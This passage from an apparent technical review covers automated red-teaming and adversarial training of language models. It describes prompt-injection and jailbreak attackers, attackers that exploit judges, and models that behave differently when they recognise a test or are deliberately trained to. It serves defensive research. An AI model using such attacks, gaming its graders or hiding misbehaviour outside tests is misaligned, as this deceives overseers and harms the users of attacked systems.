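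A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the defender, leaving out details such as account numbers. An algorithm condenses these descriptions into a small dictionary of strategies, and another language model scores from 0 to 1 how fully the dictionary explains a new attack. Only successful attacks earn a bonus, which is 1 minus this score. The method regularly rebuilds the dictionary and keeps the old strategies in it, so a new strategy soon stops earning a bonus and the attacker can't regain one by returning to an old strategy.

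Lee and colleagues instead use a *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, to train the attacker to sample attacks in proportion to their reward. Suppose one attack has a reward of 2 and eight others each have a reward of 1. An attacker that maximizes reward uses only the best attack, whereas a proportional sampler uses it 20% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time.

How much this helps depends on how the reward grows with the attack's score. Lee and colleagues use exp(score/β), multiplied by a factor that favors natural-sounding prompts. If two equally natural attacks have scores that differ by 0.1, the better one is 1.1 times as likely when β is 1, but about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.01. They tried values across this range, and the attacker lost either diversity or success. To address this, they saved every good prompt found during training, then trained a new attacker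 to imitate them all equally. This raised the success rate on Gemma-2b from 12% to 85%. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stable-GFlowNet* that GFlowNets are themselves prone to unstable training and mode collapse, and that noisy rewards make the collapse worse.

Changing the defender can also make the attacks more diverse. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) periodically trains the defender to refuse the attacks found so far, then restarts the attacker from its original weights. The old attacks no longer earn a reward, so the attacker has to find others. This resembles the loop that fixes one new kind of failure per round. It added only 6% to the training time, and the diversity of the attacks leveled off after five rounds. OpenAI's GPT-Red instead trains the attacker against many defenders.

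### Measuring diversity

The most common measure of diversity is the average *cosine distance* between the *embeddings* of all pairs of attacks. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The cosine distance between two embeddings is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite.

It makes sense to measure diversity only among successful attacks, because attacks can have a high average distance from one another and still fail. When Lee and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7b, the attacker with a novelty reward had an average distance of 0.85 but never succeeded. Their GFlowNet attacker had a lower average distance, 0.68, and succeeded 63% of the time.

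Average distance also doesn't measure how many kinds of attack a set contains. Two equal groups of attacks with opposite embeddings have an average distance of 1.0, while ten equal groups with embeddings at right angles to each other have an average of only 0.9. In practice, Yun and colleagues found that some sets of prompts had a high average distance but were concentrated in a few categories. One attacker mostly asked how to find somebody's home address.

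They therefore add a measure based on a safety classifier's harm categories. The distance between two prompts is 0 if they belong to the same category and 1 otherwise, so the average distance is the chance that two randomly chosen prompts fall in different categories. But a harm category doesn't identify the cause of a failure. One trick, such as announcing that the user's task is complete, could produce failures in every category, and correcting the model's response to that trick might fix them all. Two prompts in the same category may also need different fixes.

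The score that He and colleagues use is closer to the cause because it compares strategies. They tested whether the strategies each attacker found could explain a set of attacks it had never seen. On the model Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer, an existing attacker, stopped rising at about 0.20, while their own attacker reached about 0.60. However, they have not checked the language model that does the scoring against human judgments.

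Testing attacks on other models measures their diversity indirectly. The nearly identical prompts that worked on Gemma-2b failed on nine of ten other models, while the attacks from the full method of Lee and colleagues worked between 23% and 77% of the time on all ten. But a single trick can also transfer widely if many models share a weakness, as those prompts did on the tenth model. A varied set of attacks may also fail to transfer because it exploits weaknesses that only one model has, though these are still worth fixing in that model.

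### Whether diverse training sets make models more robust

In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect cars in road scenes. They generated artificial scenes, recorded the features of those where the network failed, and used patterns in these features to generate more failures. Adding the failures to the training data improved the detector more than standard techniques for altering images did. This is good evidence for training on counterexamples, but the standard techniques don't look for failures, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from diversity.

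Human attackers can write diverse counterexamples over many rounds. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, asked people to write examples that would fool a model that judged whether a passage supports a statement. They updated the model and repeated this for 20 rounds. Models trained on the resulting data made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test set than models trained on examples that people wrote without trying to fool a model.

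Earlier projects of this kind stopped after one to three rounds. They fixed some types of error but did not reliably improve performance beyond adversarial tests. That fits the ten-kinds example, in which three rounds would leave seven kinds of failure unfixed. The adversarial examples had more varied wording and grammar, but they were also harder and contained fewer accidental clues to the right answer, so diversity may explain only part of the gain.

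Yun and colleagues fixed the number of examples. They collected 1,024 prompts with each method, trained four small language models to refuse them, and measured how often the models then resisted attacks from all the methods:

| Source of the 1,024 training prompts | Attacks resisted, on average |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 39.6% |
| Attacker trained to imitate known toxic prompts | 55.8% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 81.5% |
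| Reinforcement learning with a novelty reward | 82.9% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% |
| GFlowNet with a periodically retrained defender | 99.7% |

The attacker that imitated known prompts did badly because few of its prompts worked. Variety helps only if the examples are real failures. The novelty reward improved on plain reinforcement learning by just 1.4 points, which is within the variation between runs.

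The test somewhat favors the winning method because it includes that method's own attacks. But the advantage also appears when the two GFlowNet methods are tested on each other's attacks. Models trained on prompts from the plain GFlowNet failed on 31% of the attacks found with a retrained defender, while models trained on the latter failed on only 0.07% of the plain GFlowNet's attacks. Yun and colleagues also took prompts they had found by attacking a model with 1.5 billion parameters and used them to train nine other models, the largest with 70 billion. Each then resisted at least 97% of attacks.

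A language model can also fail in several ways on one prompt, because it samples its responses randomly. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, kept the prompts fixed and varied how they sampled the responses. Their method starts 1,024 short responses, repeatedly drops those that resemble others, and finishes only 64. They then trained a model to prefer refusals over the unsafe responses among those 64.

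Before training, the attack success rate was 75%. Training on 64 independently sampled responses per prompt lowered it to 36%, and training on the more diverse responses from Hajra and colleagues' method lowered it to 24%. Diverse beam search, a rival method meant to increase variety, lowered it only to 41%. Its responses often differed only in small details, and on one of the models they scored as less diverse than independent samples on all nine measures used. These results support the case for diversity, but Hajra and colleagues fixed the number of responses and not the number of unsafe ones. Their method usually found more unsafe responses than independent sampling, so the model probably had more failures to learn from as well as more varied ones.

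He and colleagues show that a more successful attacker can produce worse training data. They compared RL-Hammer with another attacker, PISmith, on 560 training tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%. They then trained defenders on each attacker's successful attacks, using either reinforcement learning or *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model to copy correct actions. This table gives the success rate of the strongest of three new attacks on each defender:

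| Defender and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | Attacks from the strategy-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's attacks produced a less robust defender than RL-Hammer's in three of the four cases, even though there were more PISmith attacks. But the test had only 40 tasks, so each task counts for 2.5 points, and two of the four differences amount to a single task each. Only the 20-point gap in the top row is large.

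The strategy-based reward produced the best defender every time, which is stronger evidence. Its training sets were also the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B compared with 7,132 from PISmith and 4,282 from RL-Hammer. Size alone probably doesn't explain the result, since defenders trained on PISmith's sets usually did worse than those trained on RL-Hammer's smaller ones, but the experiment doesn't separate size from diversity.

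The training method can matter more than the choice of attacks. With PISmith's attacks on Qwen3-4B, switching from reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning lowered the success rate of new attacks from 47.5% to 12.5%, a larger improvement than either of the other attack sets gave under reinforcement learning. But the model trained with supervised fine-tuning completed 53.6% of tasks when not under attack, compared with 60.8% for the one trained with reinforcement learning and 61.9% for the original model.

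## Counterexamples that are false, unfixable or unlikely

A large and varied set of counterexamples helps only if the model should learn from them. Some reported violations are the grader's mistakes. Others are real, but no model could avoid them, or they occur on inputs that nobody will ever send. Searching for the most severe violation can turn up more of these cases, because impossible tasks, bizarre inputs and outputs that the grader misjudges often get the most extreme scores.

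### Approximate verifiers

Exact verification is slow, so some verifiers check a simpler network instead. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) considers specifications that cap a network's output at a limit c. The verifier builds a simpler network whose output is never lower than the original's, so if the simpler network stays below c, the original does too. But the simpler network can exceed c when the original doesn't. If c is 10, for example, an input that gives 11 on the simpler network and 8 on the original is a *spurious* counterexample.

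Running the original network on the input shows that the counterexample is false. The verifier then uses that input to build a closer approximation of the network and tries again, as *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) explains. The false counterexample wastes some computation but never reaches the learner.

Without this check, one false counterexample can prevent the loop from finding a solution. In the CEGIS search for a constant h with hx = x + x, a false report that 2 fails would have removed the only correct candidate.

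### What each false answer costs

A learner can tolerate false counterexamples if it lowers its confidence in the candidates they contradict instead of ruling those candidates out. In *Sorting from Counterexamples*, Alon, Moran and Moran (2026) calculate how much this slows learning. Their learner tries to find an unknown ranking of n items by proposing complete rankings. After each proposal, it receives a pair of items that it supposedly put in the wrong order. Up to k of these answers may be false, and the learner isn't told k.

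With n items, the learner needs on the order of n log n queries if every answer is true, the same as ordinary sorting. With k false answers, it needs on the order of n log n + nk, and no learner can do better by more than a constant factor. Each false answer therefore adds about n queries.

To see why, imagine n conditions that form a circle: item 1 comes before item 2, 2 before 3, and so on, and item n comes before item 1. No ranking can meet all of them, so an opponent can always answer with a condition that the learner's proposal breaks. But n rankings break exactly one condition each, and any one answer is false for only one of these rankings. If up to k answers can be false, the learner must receive the same answer k + 1 times to rule that ranking out. Ruling out all but one takes (n − 1)(k + 1) answers. For 100 items, that is 99 answers if none can be false and 1,089 if ten can.

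False answers force the learner to make many more proposals because each proposal must be a valid ranking. If the learner could propose a majority vote of the candidates, much as the halving algorithm does, even when the result isn't a valid ranking, it would need far fewer proposals, on the order of n log n + k. These figures describe the worst case, and random errors may do less damage.

### Faulty graders

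Running a language model again doesn't settle whether its output was harmful. A grader has to decide, and the grader is usually a list of phrases or another language model. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test that reported many successful attacks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. By its estimate, typical phrase-matching graders flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless replies. Bayes' rule then gives the share of flagged replies that are real:

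| Attacks that really succeed | Flagged replies that are real successes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 75% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 1% | 3% |

Attacks succeed less often as the defender improves, so a grader that was accurate enough in the first round can produce mostly false counterexamples in later rounds.

Searching harder also produces more false counterexamples. The Best-of-N attack samples up to 10,000 responses to variations of one request and keeps the response that a grader rates most harmful. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 would produce about ten false successes in 10,000 harmless responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that one automatic grader had flagged as harmful. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after a correction for false positives.

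On a balanced sample of these flagged responses, other graders did little better than chance. They would do better on ordinary outputs, which include many obvious refusals that the first grader had screened out of this sample. But accuracy on flagged responses is more important here because the training loop learns from them. Combining several graders didn't solve the problem because they tend to make the same mistakes. It helped more to collect several flagged responses to the same harmful request before concluding that the model had failed.

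An attacker trained on a grader's score can learn to fool the grader. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes such an attack, and found no clear sign in human ratings that responses became more harmful as its attacks were optimized. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that attacks containing nonsense strings may confuse a model into giving nonsense answers, which common graders count as successes.

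Sometimes the specification is at fault. Suppose a model that is asked for fake news writes an obvious joke about a pizza-powered car. It followed the instruction, but the result couldn't plausibly harm anyone. *What Counts as Attack Success* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none.

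They also ran eight graders on the same 1,040 responses from two models. OpenAI's moderation tool put the attack's success rate at 3.5% on Llama-2 and 7.7% on Llama-3, mainly because it flagged Llama-3's refusals to discuss bombs. A HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, mainly because it didn't count much of Llama-3's fake news and fake reviews. A human annotator found almost no difference between the models. That was one person's judgment, but the moderation tool was clearly wrong to count refusals as successful attacks.

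Developers can avoid some of these errors by deciding in advance what would prove a violation. In *ACEA* (2026), a program checks for a declared marker, and a language model grades only the cases that can't be decided with a marker. The marker must be something a refusal wouldn't contain, such as a planted password. Wallace and colleagues also give GPT-Red no reward for attacks that break the rules of the test.

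Human review is slower but still useful. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. A language-model grader flagged some runs, and human reviewers checked a subset of these and found that every run they checked was a false positive.

### Impossible tasks and regret

A real violation is useless for training if no model of the kind being trained can satisfy the specification on that input. Mislabeled images cause a similar problem in adversarial training. An unfixable counterexample still shows the developer that the specification or the type of model has to change, but training on it may damage the model's other behavior.

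Rewarding an adversary only for failures encourages it to look for such cases. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to navigate mazes built by an adversary. When the adversary's reward was the negative of the agent's, it built mazes with unreachable goals.

Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent, the antagonist, and calls the agent it is trying to train the protagonist. The adversary's reward is the *regret*, which is the antagonist's reward minus the protagonist's. Here are four mazes with made-up rewards:

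| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Adversary's reward for pure failure | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long route that only the antagonist finds | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Short route that only the antagonist finds | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Easy for both | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |

An adversary rewarded only for the protagonist's failure gets the same reward for each of the first three mazes, and the one with the walled-off goal is its safest choice because the protagonist can never learn to reach the goal. An adversary rewarded for regret gets nothing for that maze, because the antagonist can't reach the goal either. It favors the easiest maze that the protagonist fails, because the antagonist gets a higher reward for finishing quickly. Once the protagonist masters the easy mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones.

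Impossible tasks also make the worst case useless for comparing agents. If one permitted maze is impossible, every agent's worst-case score is zero, however well it does on the others. Dennis and colleagues prove that minimizing worst-case regret avoids this problem. If some agent can succeed on every solvable task, and rewards separate success clearly enough from failure, this rule selects such an agent.

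They then tested the agents on mazes designed by people. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against pure failure and 0% for agents trained on random mazes. In a second difficult maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. These percentages are rough because they come from five training runs with ten trials each, but PAIRED's agents did best in both mazes.

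How well regret works depends on how good the antagonist is. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) explains that if the antagonist stops improving, the adversary can't train the protagonist any further. A solvable maze that neither agent solves gets zero regret, the same as an impossible maze. The adversary can also raise its reward by favoring the antagonist instead of setting a fair test, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) lists PAIRED among its examples of systems that learned to collude.

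### Learnability

A simpler rule, which needs no second agent, scores each task by its *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model succeeds. Learnability is 0.25 at p = 0.5, about 0.01 at p = 0.99, and zero if the model always succeeds or always fails. Here p measures how often the model produces a success to learn from, and 1 − p measures how much it can still improve.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) adopted this rule after examining the approximations of regret that most methods use in practice. In a robot navigation task, one approximation did not correlate with learnability, and the other was so noisy that it often selected tasks the robot had already mastered. Their method tries the current agent on thousands of random tasks and trains on those with the highest learnability, mixed with random ones. It outperformed the regret-based methods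 in four test domains.

*Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) applies the rule to language models. A common form of reinforcement learning samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above their average. If all the answers fail, none scores above average, so the model learns nothing. With eight answers, the chance of getting both successes and failures is 99% when the success rate p is 0.5, but only 8% when p is 0.01 or 0.99.

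The developer has to estimate p, and a few attempts are often too few to do so. At p = 0.01, eight attempts all fail 92% of the time, so a solvable question usually looks impossible. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured*, looked at 218 questions that had never produced a reward in at least one of five training runs. In a later test with 128 attempts per question, the model solved 116 of them at least once. They also used 8 to 16 attempts per question to label which questions were hard, and the sets of hard questions from repeated measurements overlapped by only 63% to 73%. They project that 90% overlap would take about 242 attempts per question.

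Predicting p from a question's text avoids some of these attempts but can also mislead. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) notes that a prediction of 0.5 may cover a mix of very easy and very hard questions. If the model always solves half of them and never solves the rest, their true learnability is zero. *Goldilocks RL* therefore trains its predictor on how much the rewards actually vary.

A model may learn little from a question even when it sometimes answers it correctly. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied math questions that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. Among the questions where the model earned some reward in training, it hardly improved on about half. Including one correct answer in every group of eight didn't close the gap between these questions and the rest, and neither did training the model to copy correct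 answers. Chakma and colleagues repeated part of this work and found that the model did improve on the "unlearnable" questions, at roughly a third of the rate for other hard ones. Models therefore do seem to learn these questions more slowly, but "unlearnable" is too strong a word.

Choosing questions by learnability may also be unnecessary if the training data already cover a smooth range of difficulty. In experiments on multiplication, *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) found that models learned shorter problems first, which helped them with longer ones. Large gaps in difficulty caused long plateaus.

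Learnability is a poor guide to which failures matter. If an assistant leaks passwords in 1% of attacks, the learnability of those attacks is only about 0.01, but a million attacks would cause 10,000 leaks. A developer who trained only on inputs with p near one half would exclude these attacks.

### The worst failure or the most likely one

Worst-case search ignores how often an input occurs. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most probable failure instead. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system to find the likeliest ways for two aircraft to nearly collide. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

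maximize P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

Here each s is a state of the simulation, each a is a disturbance, such as a sensor error, that the search chooses, and E is the set of failures.

Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that a search rewarded for likely actions may learn to take only those and never reach a failure. They used a stronger exploration method to find failures of a simulated car at a pedestrian crossing, in scenarios where other reinforcement-learning methods couldn't find any. *ASTPrompter* (2024) applies adaptive stress testing to language models by looking for prompts that are likely as text and still lead to unsafe replies.

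One way to combine the two approaches is to multiply severity by probability. Suppose an email assistant has two faults, and that severity is proportional to the harm done:

| Fault | Severity | Chance per ordinary email | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks passwords when an email contains a certain 40-character string | 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |
| Replies to the wrong colleague | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |

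The wrong replies do 100 times as much expected harm, so if all email is ordinary, the developer should fix them first.

But an attacker who discovers the string can put it in every message, however rare it is in ordinary email. If one email in 100,000 comes from such an attacker, the expected harm from the leak rises to 0.01, 100 times that of the wrong replies. The two expected harms are equal if the attacker sends one email in ten million.

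Probability is a sensible guide to how much a counterexample matters when the cause is weather or sensor noise, which occur regardless of a system's weaknesses. If someone may attack the system, the relevant probability is that they find the fault and can use it. The results of an adaptive search don't measure how often failures occur in ordinary use. *CART* (2026), which describes a red-teaming tool that scores failures partly by severity and reproducibility, cautions that the share of tests spent on a type of failure doesn't estimate how common it is in the real world.

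### Inputs that look like tests

An unrealistic input can also change the model's behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six open-weight models. In all six, the classifier distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance.

Recognizing a test doesn't always affect what a model does, and the evidence about its effect is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers altered the model's activations so that it was less likely to mention being tested, and it became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. Testing the unaltered model had therefore missed real failures. But *Models may behave worse when eval aware* argues that awareness can also make behavior worse. A model that treats a scenario as fiction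 might do things it wouldn't do in real use, and the test would then produce false counterexamples.

Other results suggest that the effect is often small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study that measured the "compliance gap", the difference in a model's behavior between the two settings. Only five of the 25 models had a gap of more than 1%. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* describes experiments that added statements about being tested to a model's reasoning or removed them. The results suggest that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards. However, a model may still recognize the test after the statement is removed, so these experiments can't rule out a larger effect.

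Training on inputs that look like tests also risks teaching the model to behave well only in tests. Models can learn this kind of rule. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained to add type hints (optional notes in Python code) during evaluations but not in deployment. It is less clear how often ordinary safety training does this by accident.

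Making tests more realistic helps up to a point. Souly and colleagues closely imitated a real coding tool, and on ordinary tasks the best of their models distinguished simulated sessions from real ones only 62% of the time. But the models still found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real sessions. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that a model's awareness of being tested depends on whether the task is plausible, rather than on how realistic the scenario is. This is a particular problem for severe counterexamples, because the most dangerous tasks are often ones a model would rarely receive in ordinary use.

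In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI tests a new model on a representative sample of real conversations, which avoids most of the cues. OpenAI also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Such samples are good for estimating how often a model fails in ordinary use, but contain few examples of a rare failure that an attacker could trigger at will.

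## Automated red-teaming of language models as a training loop

In automated red-teaming, a language model searches for counterexamples, so training can improve this attacker along with the model it tests. A developer has to decide whether to train the attacker, how to reward it and what to do with its old attacks. Several recent experiments vary these choices, although most change more than one at a time.

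### One round

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red by *self-play*, in which an attacker and its defenders train against each other. A round goes like this:

1. The system picks a task, such as a web search or a coding job, and one of several defenders to carry it out.
2. It chooses a place where an outsider could insert text, such as one search result or one email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender delete files.
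3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises. It then submits a final version, and the system discards the trial runs.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and the attacker earns nothing for those.
5. The defender resumes its task with the attack in place.
6. The attacker earns a reward for achieving its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.
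7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The attacker is a falsifier, and the judge in step 6 provides the satisfaction function. For prompt injection, the judge mostly checks whether the attack achieved its goal. For requests for harmful information, it scores how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible, so the attacker's reward depends on how harmful the answer is.

Step 3 makes the search more efficient. In a test with an untrained attacker, revising one attack over many queries succeeded more often than making independent attempts with the same number of queries.

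Attackers also find faults in the specification. In one task, the defender had instructions never to use Unicode symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic check counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often exploit such ambiguous cases, and a defender that trains on them learns nothing about security.

Whether the judge compares replies or scores them one at a time can greatly affect the result of training. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGame, a loop from Meta that trains a separate attacker and defender at the same time. Its judge compares two replies and picks the better one. When the judge instead scored each reply separately, attacks on the finished model succeeded 14.1% of the time, up from 4.7%, on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The scores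 recorded during training had looked better, so the models had probably learned to exploit the judge.

### Corrected answers or rewards

Supervised fine-tuning needs a good reply to each attack, usually written by another model, for the defender to copy. Reinforcement learning needs only a judge to score the defender's own replies, but an attack gives no training signal if the sampled replies all fail or all succeed.

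In each round, *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects successful attacks on the current model, tries several training recipes and adopts the best one that passes a set of checks. It keeps an attack for reinforcement learning only if eight sampled replies include at least one success and one failure.

In one round, the model Qwen3.6-27B was first fine-tuned to critique replies and judge whether they were safe. H-CoT, an attack method that interferes with a model's reasoning about safety, then succeeded on 13 of 50 test requests (26%). After 20 steps of reinforcement learning, it succeeded on 2 (4%). The test was small, and the 20-step version was chosen partly because it did well on this test. The reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model, so the result supports using it in addition to fine-tuning, not as a replacement for it.

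Fine-tuning alone can make attacks much less successful. Another of their models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had three rounds of fine-tuning on suitable replies and no reinforcement learning. The success rate of X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several conversation turns, fell from 98.7% to 37.7%. Fine-tuning was also the better method for robustness in prompt-injection experiments by He and colleagues, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed.

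### Frozen and trained attackers

The simplest loop uses a frozen attacker, which never changes while the defender trains. Wallace and colleagues compared three attackers in a small-scale version of their loop: a frozen model, a frozen model that could try its attacks on the defender first, and one trained by self-play. With the trained attacker, the defender's robustness to new attacks rose fastest and ended highest.

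Two other groups give figures for similar comparisons. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. They compared it with training the defender on a fixed set of prompts. In AdvGame's comparison, the frozen attacker learned only to write in the right format. The table gives attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests, many of them disguised:

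| Loop and model | Test | Before training | Fixed prompts or frozen attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame, Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | 31.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| | WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| | DAN | 36.3% | 15.0% | 10.3% |
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| | WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| | DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

Training the attacker clearly helped on WildJailbreak but helped much less on HarmBench. Self-RedTeam used about 50% more training samples than the fixed-prompt version, which may explain part of its advantage.

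In AdvGame, two other parts of the loop mattered more than training the attacker. On WildJailbreak, freezing the attacker raised the attack success rate from 8.5% to 16.6%, but replacing the judge's comparisons with scores raised it to 30.8%. AdvGame also generates attacks and replies with a running average of each model's recent weights, which smooths out sudden changes. Without the averaging, the rate was 49.5%.

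Paulus and colleagues object to using one model as both attacker and defender, because a model that can write harmful attacks on request is not a safe defender. They tested a version of AdvGame that used the same general type of reinforcement learning as Self-RedTeam, but with separate models and different rewards. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 22.3% of the time against AdvGame, compared with 41.1% against Self-RedTeam. This suggests that the separate models or the different rewards helped, but the test doesn't show which.

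### Attackers that settle on one trick

A developer can also freeze the defender and train only the attacker. Padmakumar and colleagues trained a small attacker model this way, and it got better even at attack goals outside its training. But an attacker trained this way is prone to mode collapse. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% with Self-RedTeam.

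Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender, and were more likely to narrow to a few strategies. Training the defender too did not fully prevent this narrowing, and in early self-play runs with a single defender, the attacker often still settled on a narrow class of attacks.

Their remedy was to train the attacker against many defenders, especially ones that resist different types of attack. Suppose trick A works on 90% of attempts against one defender and 10% against another, while trick B works on 60% against both. An attacker facing only the first defender should always use A. Against both defenders, always using A succeeds 50% of the time on average, and always using B succeeds 60% of the time. An attacker that probes each defender and picks the better trick succeeds 75% of the time.

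In one run with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one defender often failed on others, so the attacker had learned to tailor them to each defender. Wallace and colleagues do not measure how much the extra defenders improve a model that later trains on the attacks.

In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) train the judge as well as the attacker and defender, updating one of the three at a time. They tested two ways of keeping attacks varied, a penalty on attacks that resemble earlier successful ones and the training loop itself, which keeps changing the defender. They then ran the attackers against a weak target, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, and a stronger one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

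| How the attacker trained | Diversity score | Success on the weak target | Success on the stronger target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loop, with penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Full loop, no penalty | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Attacker only, with penalty | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Attacker only, no penalty | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The least diverse attacker was the best against the weak target and almost useless against the stronger one, so a developer who judged attackers by their success on an easy target would choose the wrong attacker. The loop increased diversity much more than the penalty did. However, the experiment measured only the attackers, so it doesn't show how robust a defender trained on each set of attacks would be.

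Attacks can become repetitive even when the defender keeps changing. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft study that trained an attacker and a defender together, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests. They tried two ways to make the attacker's word choice less predictable. One increased diversity slightly but was hard to tune. The other left the dominant strategy unchanged, presumably because an attacker can word the same trick in many ways.

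Against their most robust defender, the attack success rate fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN, whose attacks differ more from those in training. They suspect that the narrow range of training attacks explains this difference, but they did not test this by training on more varied attacks.

### Stronger attackers and better attacks

Bullwinkel and colleagues also varied the attacker's size while keeping the defender at 7 billion parameters. With a 14-billion-parameter attacker instead of a 7-billion-parameter one, the success rate fell from 31.7% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak and from 8.1% to 4.7% on HarmBench. Repeated runs with the larger attacker varied by about 5 points on WildJailbreak, so the gap there is suggestive but not conclusive. A larger attacker may also differ in ways other than strength, such as the variety of its attacks.

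Their loop normally gives the attacker a head start by training it alone first. When both models start from scratch, the defender wins too easily, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. It then sees few real counterexamples. They removed the head start and two other components, one at a time, and ran each version three times. The table gives the mean attack success rate and the standard deviation between runs:

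| Version of the loop | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% ± 5.8 |
| No head start for the attacker | 7.1% ± 1.5 | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 29.4% ± 6.0 |
| Several rewards added together, not put on a common scale first | 5.9% ± 5.0 | 30.4% ± 14.9 | 27.3% ± 4.3 |
| Attacker and defender take turns every step, not every ten | 6.0% ± 1.8 | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 28.2% ± 5.9 |

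Every removal raised the average on these three tests. But most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the main lesson may be that the full version is more consistent.

An attacker model also needs training to attack well. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared two 14-billion-parameter attackers against GPT-4.1, allowing each a single message per request. One, modified only to remove its refusals, succeeded on 22.5% of requests in the AdvBench test set. The other, trained as an attacker, succeeded on 79.1%.

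Zheng and colleagues instead varied the source of the attacks. They kept the learner, training budget and number of new attacks the same, and trained separately on attacks from three sources. H-CoT attacks then succeeded on 30%, 16% and 30% of requests, a difference of 7 requests out of 50 between the best source and the other two. When they trained on four times as many examples from the best source, the rate rose from 16% to 26%. Other settings also changed, but the short trial was a poor guide to the full run.

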